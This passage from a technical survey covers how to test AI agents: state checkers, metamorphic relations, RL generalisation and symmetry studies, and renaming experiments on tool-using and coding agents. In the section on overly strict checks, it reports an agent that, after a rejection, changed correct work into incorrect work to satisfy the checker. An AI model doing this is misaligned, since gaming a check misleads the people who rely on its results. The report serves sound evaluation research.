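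Normalisation is also useful when the agent answers in words. *LOWAGENT* (Monjur, Nisar and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of websites in five languages, standardises Unicode characters, hidden characters and numerals before comparing an answer with the expected one. It accepts an answer that contains an expected value and none of the alternatives that the task excludes, so an agent can't pass by listing several possible answers.

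### Rules on the difference between two states

A tester can write rules about what the run changed instead of storing a correct result. A program compares the initial and final states and lists the records that the agent added, edited or deleted. The refund task's state check, described earlier, consists of such rules, which allow no additions, edits or deletions except the one correct refund.

These rules carry over easily to a follow-up task with a distractor. The holiday rota is in that task's initial state, so the rule against deletions covers it, whereas a golden state would need the rota added.

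The rule against edits may be too strict for real software, where opening a file can update a list of recent documents and reading an email can mark it as read. A tester can sort the environment into what must change, what may change and what must stay the same. In the refund task, the refund table must gain a record, the access log may change, and everything else must stay the same. Monjur and colleagues check for unintended changes only where a task implies that only the requested changes are allowed.

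The tester can also write rules that read the correct values from the initial state. For example, the rules could require one refund at full price for each of Lee's orders within the return period and none for the others, instead of naming A-1042 and 80.00 euros. This rule still gives the right verdict after the tester renumbers the order or makes the keyboard returnable. The tester no longer has to translate a stored answer, but the program contains a solution to the task, and a mistake in that solution affects both versions.

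Ning, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AgentProofBench*, tested whether such rules still hold when the starting state changes. Their benchmark has 97 tasks on replicas of Linear (an issue tracker), Slack, Box (a file store) and a calendar service. A checker is a program that receives the task and the states before and after a run, and returns pass, fail or unknown.

One Linear task asks the agent to assign a garden plot, B3, to Rashida and keep its initial status. That status is Active in the original version and Dormant in the changed version, so a correct agent leaves it Dormant in the changed version. One checker written by a language model hard-coded "Active", so in the changed version it rejected the correct result and accepted an agent that switched the plot to Active. Another checker from the same model compared the final status with the initial one and judged every result correctly.

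The main reuse experiment covered 48 tasks. Two language models, DeepSeek Flash and DeepSeek Pro, each wrote two checkers per task from only the original version of the task. The researchers then kept the checkers and instructions fixed and changed the starting states in two ways. A background change altered data unrelated to the task, as in an invariance relation. A related change altered a person, value or set of files that the correct result depended on.

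| | Flash checkers | Pro checkers |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy, original state | 96.35% | 92.45% |
| Balanced accuracy, background change | 96.35% | 92.45% |
| Balanced accuracy, related change | 93.23% | 90.36% |
| Correct on every result, original state | 89 of 96 | 83 of 96 |
| Correct on every result, related change | 83 of 96 | 81 of 96 |

The checkers gave identical verdicts after the background changes, and most still worked after the related changes. Writing new checkers for the changed state did not clearly help. It raised balanced accuracy by 1.56 percentage points for Flash and 4.95 for Pro, but both 95% intervals include zero. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of valid results that the checker accepts and the share of invalid results that it rejects.

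### Tasks with several correct outcomes

If the policy allows either a card refund or a gift card, the tester can store both results and accept a run that matches either. A list works well for a few clear options, but it doubles in length with each additional refundable order, so ten orders have 1,024 correct final states. A rule that each order must have one full refund by an allowed method covers them all.

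Ning and colleagues included a second valid result for 42 of the 48 tasks in the reuse experiment, which tests whether a checker accepts legitimate variation. They sometimes found it hard to decide which variations were legitimate, and they dropped three tasks from the wider benchmark because the instructions left a boundary unclear. One concerned the formatting around sections the agent had to preserve, and another concerned where an event's title ended and a phrase about its attendees began.

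The researchers also had another model, GPT-6 Astra, judge 195 final states without seeing the reference verdicts. It could decide 192 of them and agreed with the reference on 191. In the other case, the agent had created the requested issue but left an extra, unused label with the same name as the required one. The reference rules treated the extra label as an error, but GPT-6 Astra did not. The agreement supports the reference rules, although a model's judgment is weaker evidence than an independent human review.

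### How often checks are wrong

In the best-known audit, Cuadron and colleagues at Amazon validated the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench by hand. Princeton's *Benchmark* page for these tasks, which links to their paper, lists 24 as having known problems in grading or task specification, including wrong answer keys, keys that contradict the airline's policy, ambiguous descriptions and requests for dates that have already passed. Princeton now uses the other 26 tasks for its main results. The *Τ bench* entry on systems-analysis.ru reports that the maintainers released corrected task sets in March 2026 and marked the original version as outdated.

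*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) compares this audit with another manual one and with reviews by GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The two models received the transcript, policy and answer key of each failed run and decided whether the agent or the benchmark was at fault. Because they reviewed only failed runs, this method can find keys that reject correct work but not keys that accept incorrect work.

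Golden states and hand-written checks take a long time to produce. *VeriEvolve* (Li, Yuksel and colleagues, 2026) cites several hours of expert effort for each task and verifier in MCPMark, a benchmark of tool-using agents. It used language models to write the checks instead, for 30 file-management tasks. The new checks agreed with MCPMark's verifiers on all 141 test states generated while building the checks, and on 113 of 122 states that agents later produced. Among the agents' states, the checks wrongly accepted 3 of the 75 that MCPMark's verifiers rejected (4%) and wrongly rejected 6 of the 47 that the verifiers accepted (13%). The perfect score on the generated states overestimated their accuracy, probably because the agents made mistakes and found valid solutions that those states didn't cover.

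Checkers written by models tend to be strict in AgentProofBench too. On tasks about collections of items, checkers written by DeepSeek Flash accepted 3.5% of invalid results and 77.8% of valid ones. When the same model judged each result directly by querying the service, it accepted 31.7% of invalid results and 98.6% of valid ones. Compared with direct judgement, generated checkers will therefore miss fewer violations but report more false ones.

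An overly strict check can also cause damage if the agent receives its verdict. In one AgentProofBench task, an agent correctly assigned issues to the current Backend team, but the checker accepted only the old team and rejected the result. The agent was told only that its work was not accepted. It then moved two issues to the old team, and the checker accepted the incorrect result.

### False violations and hidden ones

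The effect of these errors on a metamorphic test depends on whether they are the same for both versions of a task. Let a be the probability that a check rejects a correct run and b the probability that it accepts an incorrect one. An agent with a true success rate of p then has a measured success rate of

p(1 − a) + (1 − p)b.

If the agent's true rate on the follow-up task is q, and a and b are the same for both versions, the measured success drop is

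(p − q)(1 − a − b).

Errors of this kind shrink a real drop but can't create one. With the rates from the file-management tasks (a = 13%, b = 4%), a true drop of 20 percentage points would appear as about 17.

Wrong answer keys can shrink the measured drop much further. Suppose an agent fails 24 of 50 tasks both before and after the tester's change because the keys are wrong, and its success on the other 26 falls from 80% to 60%. Its measured success over all 50 tasks falls from 41.6% to 31.2%, a drop of about 10 points, compared with 20 points on the tasks with correct keys.

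A check with different error rates on the two versions of a task can show a drop in success where none exists. Suppose the agent succeeds 80% of the time on both versions, and the check is perfect on the source task but rejects 10% of correct runs on the follow-up task. Measured success falls from 80% to 72% entirely because of the check. This could happen if the check accepts only card refunds and the new layout leads the agent to choose gift cards more often.

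A loose check can miss a real violation. Suppose an agent refunds only the headphones at first, but refunds both orders after the tester moves the keyboard to the top of the list. A check that looks only for the 80.00 euro refund passes both runs.

In the experiment with reused checkers, background changes had no effect on the checkers' verdicts, while related changes made some of them wrong. This suggests that unequal errors are most likely after related changes, so testers who write output-changing relations should review their checks most carefully. The evidence comes from programs written by two related models, so it may not hold for rules that people write.

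A tester can look for these problems before running any agent. For each version of a task, the check should accept a known correct result and each permitted alternative, and reject an incorrect result and an environment in which the agent did nothing. For an output-changing relation, the tester can also replay the decision that was correct in the source task, which should now fail. When Ning and colleagues replayed old decisions, the reused checkers wrongly accepted 6 of 96 for Flash and 5 of 96 for Pro. One of these checkers had judged all 12 ordinary test results for its task correctly, but it accepted the replay because it missed one of the nine files that the instruction now covered.

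## Earlier tests of reinforcement-learning agents under varied levels and symmetric observations

Researchers were testing agents in changed environments before language models could operate a shop's database. These agents learned to play video games by reinforcement learning, which uses rewards to adjust a policy, the rule that picks an action from what the agent observes. For years the standard benchmark was the Arcade Learning Environment, a collection of Atari games, and researchers usually trained and tested an agent on the same game. Each game plays out nearly the same way every time, so an agent could get a high score through skill or by memorising a series of moves.

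### Memorised levels

In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) built a game called CoinRun to tell the two apart. A character starts at the left end of a level and has to reach a coin at the right end without touching an obstacle. A program generates each level from a number called a seed, so the researchers could train an agent on one set of levels and test it on others from the same generator.

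"Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning" trained nine agents on the video game CoinRun, eight on fixed sets of between 100 and 16,000 levels and one on an unlimited supply, of which it saw about 2 million. Each agent trained for 256 million steps. Agents with fewer than 4,000 training levels did substantially better on those levels than on new ones, and the gap was still noticeable at 16,000. The agent with the unlimited supply did best on new levels.

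Researchers had often used randomness, such as random starting positions, to prevent memorisation, but Cobbe and colleagues cite a study of mazes in which agents memorised the levels anyway. In CoinRun, however, replacing some of the agent's actions with random ones during training improved performance on new levels more than any of the four standard remedies the team borrowed from other areas of machine learning. The team expected the benefit to vary widely between games.

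To gather evidence from more than one game, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) built Procgen, a set of 16 generated games, in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*. They varied the training set from 100 to 100,000 levels. Agents overfitted small sets in almost every game and needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between training and test scores. In many games, training on more levels eventually raised the training score too, probably because the agents had learned skills that worked across levels. In others the gap was small only because the agents played badly on both sets. The success drop has the same weakness, since an agent that fails nearly every source task can hardly do worse on the follow-up tasks.

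Another Procgen experiment imitated the Atari setup by giving the agent the same levels in the same order in every episode (one attempt, from start to finish). The agent reached each new level only after completing the previous one. Agents became competent at the first several levels in most games. When the researchers shuffled the order, scores fell sharply. They concluded that the agents had learned "almost nothing" about the levels in general.

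*Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* (2021) describes a competition whose organisers evaluated entries on four additional games that they had held back. *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023) still reports significant gaps between performance on training and test levels in all 16 Procgen games, even for PPO, a widely used training algorithm.

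Testing on new levels from the same generator can also miss a fault. In CoinRun the coin is always at the right end of the level, so an agent that learned to collect the coin and one that learned to run right score the same on every level the generator produces. When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin elsewhere in 2022, their trained agents often ran past it to the end of the level.

### Background detail

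In 2019 Song, Jiang and colleagues named one way that memorisation happens "observational overfitting". They split an observation into features that matter to the task in every level and features that only differ from level to level. An agent can learn to use the second kind because they happen to correlate with reward during training. In a *Sonic the Hedgehog* game, for example, a map of the pixels that most influenced the agent highlighted the on-screen timer and objects in the background. Sonic's levels never change, so the timer is a good guide to how far a practised player has got and what comes next, but it doesn't help on a new level. Such an agent would violate an invariance relation that requires the same behaviour when only the scenery changes.

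The team also built artificial versions of the problem by adding irrelevant, level-specific features to simple control tasks. The underlying task stayed the same, so any gap between training and test performance had to come from the observations. Larger networks tended to generalise better, even without methods designed to prevent overfitting.

In 2025, Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues simplified Atari games, for instance by having the opponent in Pong stand still after returning the ball. Human players coped with the changes, but the scores of reinforcement-learning agents fell sharply. In ordinary Pong the opponent's paddle follows the ball, so an agent can play well by watching the paddle. That shortcut fails when the paddle stops, even though the ball is still visible.

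### Symmetry

Some changes to a game leave its rules intact but change the correct action. If a maze is reflected left to right, an agent that went right should now go left. Reinforcement-learning researchers have formalized this.

They describe a game as a Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function P(s′ | s, a) that gives the probability of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s, and a reward function R(s, a) that gives the expected reward for that action. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

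In the early 2000s Ravindran and Barto worked out when one such process is a faithful, and possibly smaller, version of another. They called the correspondence a homomorphism. It consists of a map f from the states of the first process onto those of the second and, for each state s, a map α_s from the actions available in s onto those available in f(s). These maps must preserve rewards and transitions:

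R′(f(s), α_s(a)) = R(s, a)

P′(f(s′) | f(s), α_s(a)) = Σ P(t | s, a), summed over every state t with f(t) = f(s′).

The sum is needed because f may merge several states into one, and the probability of reaching the merged state must equal the total probability of reaching the original states.

In a grid of four columns and three rows, an agent and a goal can each occupy any cell, which gives 12 × 12 = 144 states. The agent gets a reward for reaching the goal. Reflection sends column x to column 5 − x and leaves the rows unchanged.

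| | Original | Reflection |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Column 1, row 2 | Column 4, row 2 |
| Goal | Column 4, row 2 | Column 1, row 2 |
| Action | Right | Left |
| Agent after the action | Column 2, row 2 | Column 3, row 2 |

In the last row of the table, column 3 is the reflection of column 2, so the reflection works. To build the smaller process, we let f leave a state alone if the goal is in the left half of the grid and reflect it otherwise. When f reflects a state, α_s swaps left and right. No state is its own mirror image, so merging each state with its mirror image leaves 72 states. Ravindran and Barto showed that an optimal policy for the smaller process translates back into an optimal policy for the original one.

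A policy is equivariant if it treats the two halves of each pair alike. Write M for the reflection of states and K for the swap of left and right, and let π(a | s) be the probability that the policy takes action a in state s. Then the policy is equivariant if, for all s and a,

π(K(a) | M(s)) = π(a | s).

A policy that goes right 90% of the time in the original grid must go left 90% of the time in the reflection. Reflection is therefore a relabelling relation, in which positions and directions are replaced by their mirror images. If the change is a new background colour, K leaves every action as it is, and the equation requires the policy to be invariant, meaning that it behaves exactly as before.

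In 2020, van der Pol and colleagues built networks that satisfy the equation by construction. On pole balancing, a grid world and Pong, these networks needed less experience to learn than ordinary ones, because what they learned in one state applied immediately to its symmetric counterparts.

A policy can be correct without being equivariant, however. Suppose the goal is one column to the right of the agent and one row up, so that going right first and going up first are equally short. A policy that goes right first in the original and up first in the reflection takes a shortest path both times, but it isn't equivariant. A tester who compared actions would report a violation, while one who checked whether the agent reached the goal by a shortest path would not.

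### Easier versions of the same problem

Some failures in a game are unavoidable. For example, traffic can cause a crash whatever the driver does. To know whether a policy could have avoided a failure, a tester would have to know the best possible play, which is the oracle problem again.

Eniser, Gros and colleagues (2022), in *Metamorphic Relations via Relaxations*, used a simple rule to find avoidable failures. If a policy solves a problem, it should also solve an easier version of it. In their first game, Highway, a car drives along a two-lane road among other cars. Removing a car ahead makes the problem easier, because the driving that avoided a crash before would still avoid one. If the policy gets through the heavier traffic but crashes in the lighter traffic, it could have avoided the crash.

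They call the easier state a relaxation. State t relaxes state s if, for every policy starting from s, there is a policy starting from t that succeeds whenever the first one does, under the same random events. Applying the definition takes little expertise because it requires comparing what is possible from the two states, not knowing which actions are right. They made a moon landing easier by lowering the ground, which gives the lander more time, and a two-legged robot's walk easier by smoothing the terrain.

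The test runs as follows:

1. A program collects varied states by playing partly at random, and keeps a new state only if it is different enough from those it already has.
2. The policy plays from each state, with the random events fixed.
3. If it fails, the program generates up to 500 slightly harder versions, each with a single change.
4. If the policy succeeds on any of these, the original failure was avoidable and counts as a bug.

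The changes have to be small. A policy that fails on a state is unlikely to succeed on a much harder one, so large changes would rarely reveal anything.

Highway was simple enough for the researchers to calculate exactly which failures were avoidable, so they could see how many the test missed. They also tried a rule that a policy that succeeded on the harder version should take the same first action on the easier one. The figures are averages over eight 24-hour runs.

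| Method | Avoidable failures found in Highway |
|---|---|
| Exact calculation | 79.8 |
| Easier-version rule | 71.2 |
| Same-action rule | 40.3 |

The easier-version rule found 89% of the avoidable failures, and the same-action rule found about half. The same-action rule also raised false alarms, which these figures leave out. In the moon-landing game, at least half of the policy's failures were unavoidable, so counting every crash as a fault would have badly overstated the policy's faults.

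When a test fixes the random events, a decision that leads to a crash under that one sequence may still be the best choice on average. Eniser and colleagues therefore also compared failure rates over 50 runs with varying events, which confirmed 98% of the bugs from the moon-landing game. But 50 runs give a rough estimate, and comparing one estimate with as many as 500 others will sometimes show a difference by chance. Eniser and colleagues left proper statistical bounds to later work.

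Like AgentAssay's rule about harder inputs, this kind of relation constrains only the chance of success and has no map h. Under such a relation, an agent that picks the right order out of two for Lee's refund should still succeed after the tester deletes the keyboard order.

Eisenhut, Torralba and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic Metamorphic Test Oracles for Action-Policy Testing*, removed the need to invent easier versions by hand. They used planning problems that have a complete formal model of states and actions, and computed from the model a bound on how much harder one state can be than another. The bound also lets a policy be tested on a state that may be harder than the one it is compared with. Suppose that reaching the goal from state t can cost at most 2 more than from state s. If the policy's plan costs 10 from s and 15 from t, the policy has made a mistake on t, because a plan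 costing 12 or less must exist. The method found bugs much more quickly than methods that searched for better plans, and combining the two worked best in almost all cases.

### Policy testing as a general tool

The easier-version rule needs little more than control over the environment, which Gimitest, a tool by Gross and colleagues, provides for many games. Most game simulators have a "reset" function, which starts an episode, and a "step" function, which carries out one action. Gimitest wraps both, so testers can run their own code before and after each call to change the environment or check a condition, without modifying the game's code.

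Gross and colleagues used it to apply the easier-version rule to Cart Pole, in which a moving cart has to keep a pole upright. A pole that starts closer to vertical is easier to balance. They found over 100 cases in which the policy balanced the pole from a harder start but dropped it from an easier one.

The number of failures a test finds doesn't show how many different weaknesses the agent has. In *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning*, Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2024) argue that a test should look for varied failures, because a developer learns little more from a hundred similar crashes than from one.

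Another of Gimitest's demonstrations reveals a broken symmetry that its developers don't mention. They trained two policies to play Connect Four against each other and varied the column of the first player's opening disc. The second player won after openings in columns 0, 3, 4 and 6, and lost after the others. Columns 2 and 4 are mirror images on the seven-column board, so the second player lost after one opening and won after its reflection. Both players were learned policies, so the result can't show which of them plays the two sides differently.

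*Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement* (Tappler, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues, 2025) deliberately tested symmetries. Its method, LEGIBLE, extracts simple rules from a trained policy's behaviour, such as "don't go north if there is a wall to the north and no food that way" in PAC-Man. It then rotates each rule in 90-degree steps to get versions for east, south and west, and forces the policy to obey all four. If the score rises significantly, the policy had learned the rule in one direction but was not applying it properly in the others.

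Across six PAC-Man levels, between 8% and 16% of such rule sets improved the score, compared with at most 4% of randomly generated rules. The results were weaker in five driving games, where 5% to 16% improved the score and random rules did better in three of the five. The significance threshold was 5%, so the lowest of these results could be largely chance. The evidence from combining the useful rules is stronger. In the full-sized PAC-Man level, combining them raised the average score from about 1,591 to 2,014, whereas doubling the training time gave 1,552.

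### What carries over to language-model agents

Testing on held-out variations applies directly to language-model agents. Tuning an agent on the refund task, with its two orders and one policy file, is close to training it on a fixed sequence of levels. Testing on versions the developer has not seen guards against overfitting, provided those versions vary the right things. As with CoinRun's coin, a thousand generated shops in which the returnable order always comes first would not expose an agent that always refunds the first order.

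The distinction between relevant and irrelevant features also carries over, and it is easier to draw in a shop than on a game screen. The return policy makes the delivery date relevant and doesn't mention the file's name or the order of the list.

Testers can also borrow a way to check that a follow-up task is possible. In *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning*, Betten, Mazouni and colleagues (2025) keep a test only if at least one of several policies passes it, and rate its difficulty by the share that fail. With language-model agents, if any one model succeeds on a redesigned page, that would show an agent can still reach the second order. A task that every model fails may still be possible, so a tester would have to inspect it by hand.

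Other parts depend on conditions that language-model agents don't meet. Cobbe's team knew which levels each agent had trained on and drew the test levels from the same generator. Nobody outside the developer knows which shops, file names and page layouts a language model saw in training, and no single generator of realistic offices exists to sample from. If an agent succeeds less often after a renaming, it may have relied on the old name in this task, or the old name may have been more familiar from its training data.

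The game tests also rely on full control of the simulator. Eniser's team could place the game in any state and replay the same random events, so one success and one failure were enough to establish an avoidable failure. They are not enough for a language-model agent, because a tester can restore a shop's database before each run but the model's output still varies.

The difference in cost matters when tests need repeated runs. Procgen's games run at thousands of steps per second on a single processor core, and each point on the CoinRun curves is an average over 10,000 episodes. Bhardwaj's prices for complex tasks on the most capable models work out at $5 to $15 per run, so 10,000 runs would cost $50,000 to $150,000. Trying 500 harder versions of a single failed task, as Eniser's team did, would cost $2,500 to $7,500.

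## Renaming files, records, tools and parameters

Renaming Lee's headphone order is a relabelling relation, so the correct result is the same 80.00 euro refund against the new order number. Renaming takes care because a name usually occurs in several places.

### Renaming one order

Suppose the shop's data is more spread out than the earlier table suggests. Delivery dates sit in a table of their own, each invoice is a file named after its order, and Lee's confirmation email links to the order's page. The tester can rename A-1042 to B-7 in five steps:

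1. Choose a new name that no other record uses and that suggests nothing about the order.
2. Write down the pair of names and replace the old one wherever it occurs.
3. Make the same replacement in the instruction and the state check.
4. Search the new environment for the old name, and confirm that the new check accepts a correct run.
5. Run the agent, then translate its result back to compare it with the source run.

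| Place | Source task | Follow-up task |
|---|---|---|
| Orders table | A-1042 | B-7 |
| Deliveries table | A-1042, 10 November | B-7, 10 November |
| Invoice file | invoice-A-1042.pdf | invoice-B-7.pdf |
| Link in the email | orders/A-1042 | orders/B-7 |
| State check | One refund, 80.00 euros, A-1042 | One refund, 80.00 euros, B-7 |

Lee's instruction contains no order number, so it stays the same.

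If the tester forgets to rename the order in the deliveries table, the agent finds order B-7 but no delivery date, because the date is still listed under A-1042. It can't tell whether the 30 days have passed. The state check then fails a careful agent that stops and reports the problem, but passes one that refunds the first order in the list. Searching for leftover copies of "A-1042" would catch the mistake, but replaying the correct refund would not, since the refund tool doesn't need the delivery date.

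Replacing too much text also causes errors. If a test renames order A-1042 to B-7, a plain find-and-replace would turn a different order, A-10425, into B-75. The tester has to match whole names and redraw any image that shows the old number, such as a scanned invoice.

Renaming a record can also change its position in a list. If the shop sorts orders by number, renaming A-1042 to B-7 moves it below A-1043, the keyboard order, which is now first. An agent that always refunds the first order would now fail, and the tester might blame the new name instead of the changed position. Choosing a name that sorts into the same place avoids this.

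When the agent finishes, the tester reverses the mapping, which turns a refund against B-7 back into one against A-1042. This works only if the mapping is one-to-one.

The tester can rename tools and parameters without changing the shop's software by putting a small program, called a wrapper, between it and the agent. The wrapper shows the agent a tool called "repay" with a parameter "purchase", and turns each call into the original "refund" with "order_id" before passing it on. The wrapper should reject calls that use the old names. Otherwise an agent that ignored the new tool list and repeated a memorised call would pass the test.

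### Names that carry information

The order number is arbitrary, but many names are informative. Suppose a folder holds "draft_a", "draft_b" and "final_report", and the instruction is to send the client the final report. If the tester renames the files "file_1", "file_2" and "file_3", the same file is still correct, but the agent may have no way to identify it. Its failure would show only that the tester had removed the evidence. The test is fair again if the report's first page is marked "Final version" or its new name is "approved_report".

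An agent can guess what a tool named "get_weather" does. If the tester renames it "z1" but keeps a description saying that it returns the current weather for a city, the agent can still choose it by reading the description. Without the description, the agent would have to call the tool to find out what it does. Even a synonym needs checking, because "get_forecast" sounds similar but refers to future weather.

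Parameter names can specify units. If a refund tool's parameter changes from "amount_cents" to "amount", and nothing else mentions cents, an agent trying to refund $80 might enter 80 and refund only 80 cents.

Testers sometimes remove informative names because they reveal information the agent should find for itself. In *EO-Gym*, an environment where agents answer questions about satellite and aerial images, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) replaced file names with meaningless codes so that a model couldn't read an image's date, location or source from its name. The agent was supposed to work these out with its tools.

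### Agents trained on one set of names

Developers often improve an agent by training its model further on trajectories that a stronger model produced, which is called trajectory-based supervised fine-tuning, or trajectory-SFT. The tuned model may learn what each action does or only which words to produce, and it scores the same either way as long as the names stay the same.

Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT*, separated the two by renaming actions in 16 environments from the benchmarks AgentBench and AgentGym. A wrapper like the one described above rejected the old names. In one version they replaced action names with synonyms, such as "find" for "search", and had several reviewers check that each kept its meaning. In the other they used meaningless names, such as "z1" and "z2", but kept the description of each action.

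The largest drops came in AgentBench's version of WebShop, a simulated online shop where the agent searches for products and clicks on them. The AgentLM models in the table are Llama 2 models tuned on AgentBench trajectories. The GPT models had no such tuning in the study.

| Model | Original names | Synonyms | Meaningless names |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 46.0 | 56.4 | 50.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 48.3 | 44.3 | 38.3 |
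| GPT-5 mini | 36.2 | 34.2 | 1.3 |
| AgentLM-7b | 55.2 | 1.3 | 2.4 |
| AgentLM-70b | 50.2 | 2.3 | 0.0 |

The AgentLM models scored at least as well as the GPT models on the original names but almost nothing on synonyms. The GPT models still performed well on synonyms, so the new names had not made the task much harder. GPT-5 mini's drop on meaningless names is harder to interpret. The model may have relied on the information in the words "search" and "click", although the other two GPT models performed well using the descriptions. In AgentGym's version of the same shop, GPT-5 mini's score fell from 21.9 to about 7 with either kind of new name.

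Tuned agents often kept issuing the old calls. In one AgentGym task, the agent sent "click", received an error message with the instruction to use "press", and sent "click" again. In SciWorld, a science-experiment simulation, a tuned Gemma 3 model with 4 billion parameters made about 13 old calls per task after the synonyms replaced the original words. Untuned models made fewer than 0.3. The exception was a database environment where the renamed word was "sql", the usual label for a block of database code. There the untuned Gemma model made about seven old calls per task, probably because it had learned the label from ordinary web pages and code. An old call is therefore evidence of a habit, but the model may not have learned that habit from the benchmark.

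Comparing each model before and after tuning shows how much of the training carries over to new names. Tuning changed the scores of Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, in three AgentGym environments by the following number of points.

| Environment | Original names | Synonyms | Meaningless names |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciWorld (science experiments) | +26.1 | +11.8 | +8.7 |
| ALFWorld (household chores) | +5.0 | −10.5 | −14.5 |
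| WebShop (online shopping) | +75.7 | +67.1 | +70.1 |

After the renaming, most of the gain from tuning remained in the shop, but less than half remained in SciWorld. In the household tasks, tuning improved the model with the original names but made it worse than its untuned version with any others.

Gu and colleagues attribute the variation to how much a model has to learn at once. SciWorld has 26 renamed actions and ALFWorld has 13, so a model that sees few examples of each may memorise their names. With few actions and many examples, it has a better chance of learning what the actions do. The number of actions can't be the whole explanation, though, because the AgentLM models collapsed on WebShop, which has only two.

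The researchers also measured preference directly by offering each action under both names. For each task, they added one to the number of calls under each name, then divided the old-name total by the new-name total. They took the geometric mean of these ratios over all tasks, so that a few long tasks would not dominate. A value of 1 means no preference. For example, a task with 20 old-name calls and no new-name calls has a ratio of 21, and a task with one new-name call and no old-name calls has a ratio of 0.5. The ordinary average of these two ratios is 10.75, but their geometric mean is about 3.2.

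This measure poorly predicts the harm done by renaming. AgentLM-70b scored 9.91 on AgentBench's household tasks, a strong preference for the old names, yet its success fell by only 10 points on average after renaming. In WebShop it scored 0.93, which suggests no preference, but its success fell by 49 points. The measure also calls for caution because a task with no valid calls counts as 1, the same as a task in which the agent used both names equally. A more direct way to test whether renaming breaks an agent is to rename the actions and measure the drop in success.

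### Why another tuned agent was unaffected

Ma and colleagues got the opposite result with EO-Gym-4B, a model they had tuned on 7,642 trajectories from their satellite-image environment. They renamed every tool the model could see and tested it on 1,436 questions. It answered 65% correctly on the first attempt before the renaming and 66% after, and 74% and 75% within three attempts. The rate of failed tool calls didn't change. They concluded that the model had learned what the tools do.

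EO-Gym's training data may explain part of the difference. Its trajectories come from several kinds of image, and the agent received only the tools relevant to each, from 5 for some radar images to 15 for images with many colour bands. Training on changing tool lists may teach a model to read the list, whereas each AgentBench and AgentGym environment had a fixed set of actions. This is a guess, because neither study varied only the tool lists.

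The EO-Gym result is also narrower because it concerns one tuned model. The effect of the new names depends on how much meaning they kept. If they still described the tools, the test is comparable to renaming with synonyms and doesn't show what the agent would do with names like "z1".

### Renaming in code

Programs contain thousands of names that the computer treats as arbitrary. Changing a variable's name from "total" to "sum" everywhere doesn't affect how the program works, as long as nothing else is called "sum". Coding agents, which read and edit a project's files and run its tests, are therefore natural subjects for applying the relation at scale.

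For his master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Are AI Agents for Code Robust to Metamorphic Transformations?*, Drăgoi (2026) tested Claude Code and Codex on 25 repair and development tasks from two Java projects. His tool renamed about 900 classes, methods and variables per task. A language model suggested new names that fitted the code, and the tool left the original name if every suggestion was already taken.

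The tool did not rename classes stored in a database or methods that programs outside the project might call, because renaming them would break something the tester can't edit. It also left alone standard Java names such as "toString", which the language relies on.

Each task has tests that the agent doesn't see, and these also had to match the new names because they refer to the code by name. Drăgoi's tool renamed the project first and saved every pair of old and new names. It then added the tests to a fresh copy of the original project and renamed that copy from the saved list, so the tests and the project used the same names. A language model updated the task description from the same list. This last step is the riskiest because a language model can miss a reference that a fixed replacement program would catch.

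Each agent attempted every version of a task ten times. After the renaming, Claude Code's average score rose by 2.6 points and Codex's fell by 0.3. Both changes were smaller than the standard deviation across repeated runs of the same task, which was 3.6 points for Claude Code and 10.6 for Codex. Drăgoi also restructured the code and shuffled the methods in two further versions, and neither caused a clear loss. He could confirm that average scores stayed within 2.5 points of the original for 19 of 25 tasks with Claude Code and 13 of 24 with Codex. Scores on the other tasks varied too much to tell. He concludes that the agents are robust in practice, though the experiment can't prove it.

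*A Jagged Frontier* (Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) did find that agents succeeded less often on rewritten projects. The study used 54 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, two benchmarks in which agents fix real problems in software projects. It tested four models, including Claude Opus 4.5, in two agent programs, for a total of 16 configurations across the two benchmarks. Each configuration ran 20 times on the original project and once on each of 20 rewritten versions. The success rate fell by 6.7 percentage points in the worst case, and the fall was statistically significant in 6 of the 16 configurations. Agents also took up to 9.9% more steps and cost up to 22.9% more, sometimes without any change in success. Most of the losses came from a small number of tasks.

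These results are compatible with Drăgoi's. One reason is that the reported falls come from a mixture of rewrites and can't be attributed to renaming. Mahmud and colleagues chose three rewrites at random from a list of 14 for each version, so renaming local variables, which was one of the 14, appeared in only about one version in five. The others included reversing conditions, rewriting loops and planting unused methods whose names came from the problem description, so that an agent searching for the name would find the wrong code.

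*Do Coding Agents Still Need a Debugger?* (2026) measures the effect of renaming separately from that of other program rewrites. Three recent models, Luna 6, Qwen 3.8 and Sol 6.1, had to locate faults in programs without tools. Renaming changed their accuracy by between −1.0 and +0.1 points, too little to distinguish from zero. Rewriting loops and adding double negatives to conditions lowered the accuracy of Luna 6 and Qwen 3.8 by between 2.1 and 3.8 points. All three models found at least 98% of the faults in the original programs, so the task may have been too easy to reveal a small effect of renaming, though it did reveal the effect of the other changes.

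Earlier studies found that language models without tools repaired fewer programs after similar rewrites, with falls of 4.1% to 16.0% in one study. Drăgoi suggests that agents avoid this loss because they can read the project, run its tests and correct their mistakes. But the models in the fault-finding study coped with renaming without this help. Newer models may depend less on familiar names, a possibility Drăgoi also raises.

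The second reason is that the studies scored agents differently. Drăgoi's score is the share of a task's tests that pass, and many of those tests passed before the agent did anything. Suppose a task has 200 tests, of which 5 check the requested change and the other 195 already pass. An agent that leaves the project untouched scores 97.5%, and one that makes the change perfectly scores 100%, so a fall in the number of solved tasks would barely change the score. Mahmud's team counted a task as solved only if every required test passed, which makes their measure much more sensitive. Drăgoi's scores were also already high, at about 94% in runs where the code compiled.

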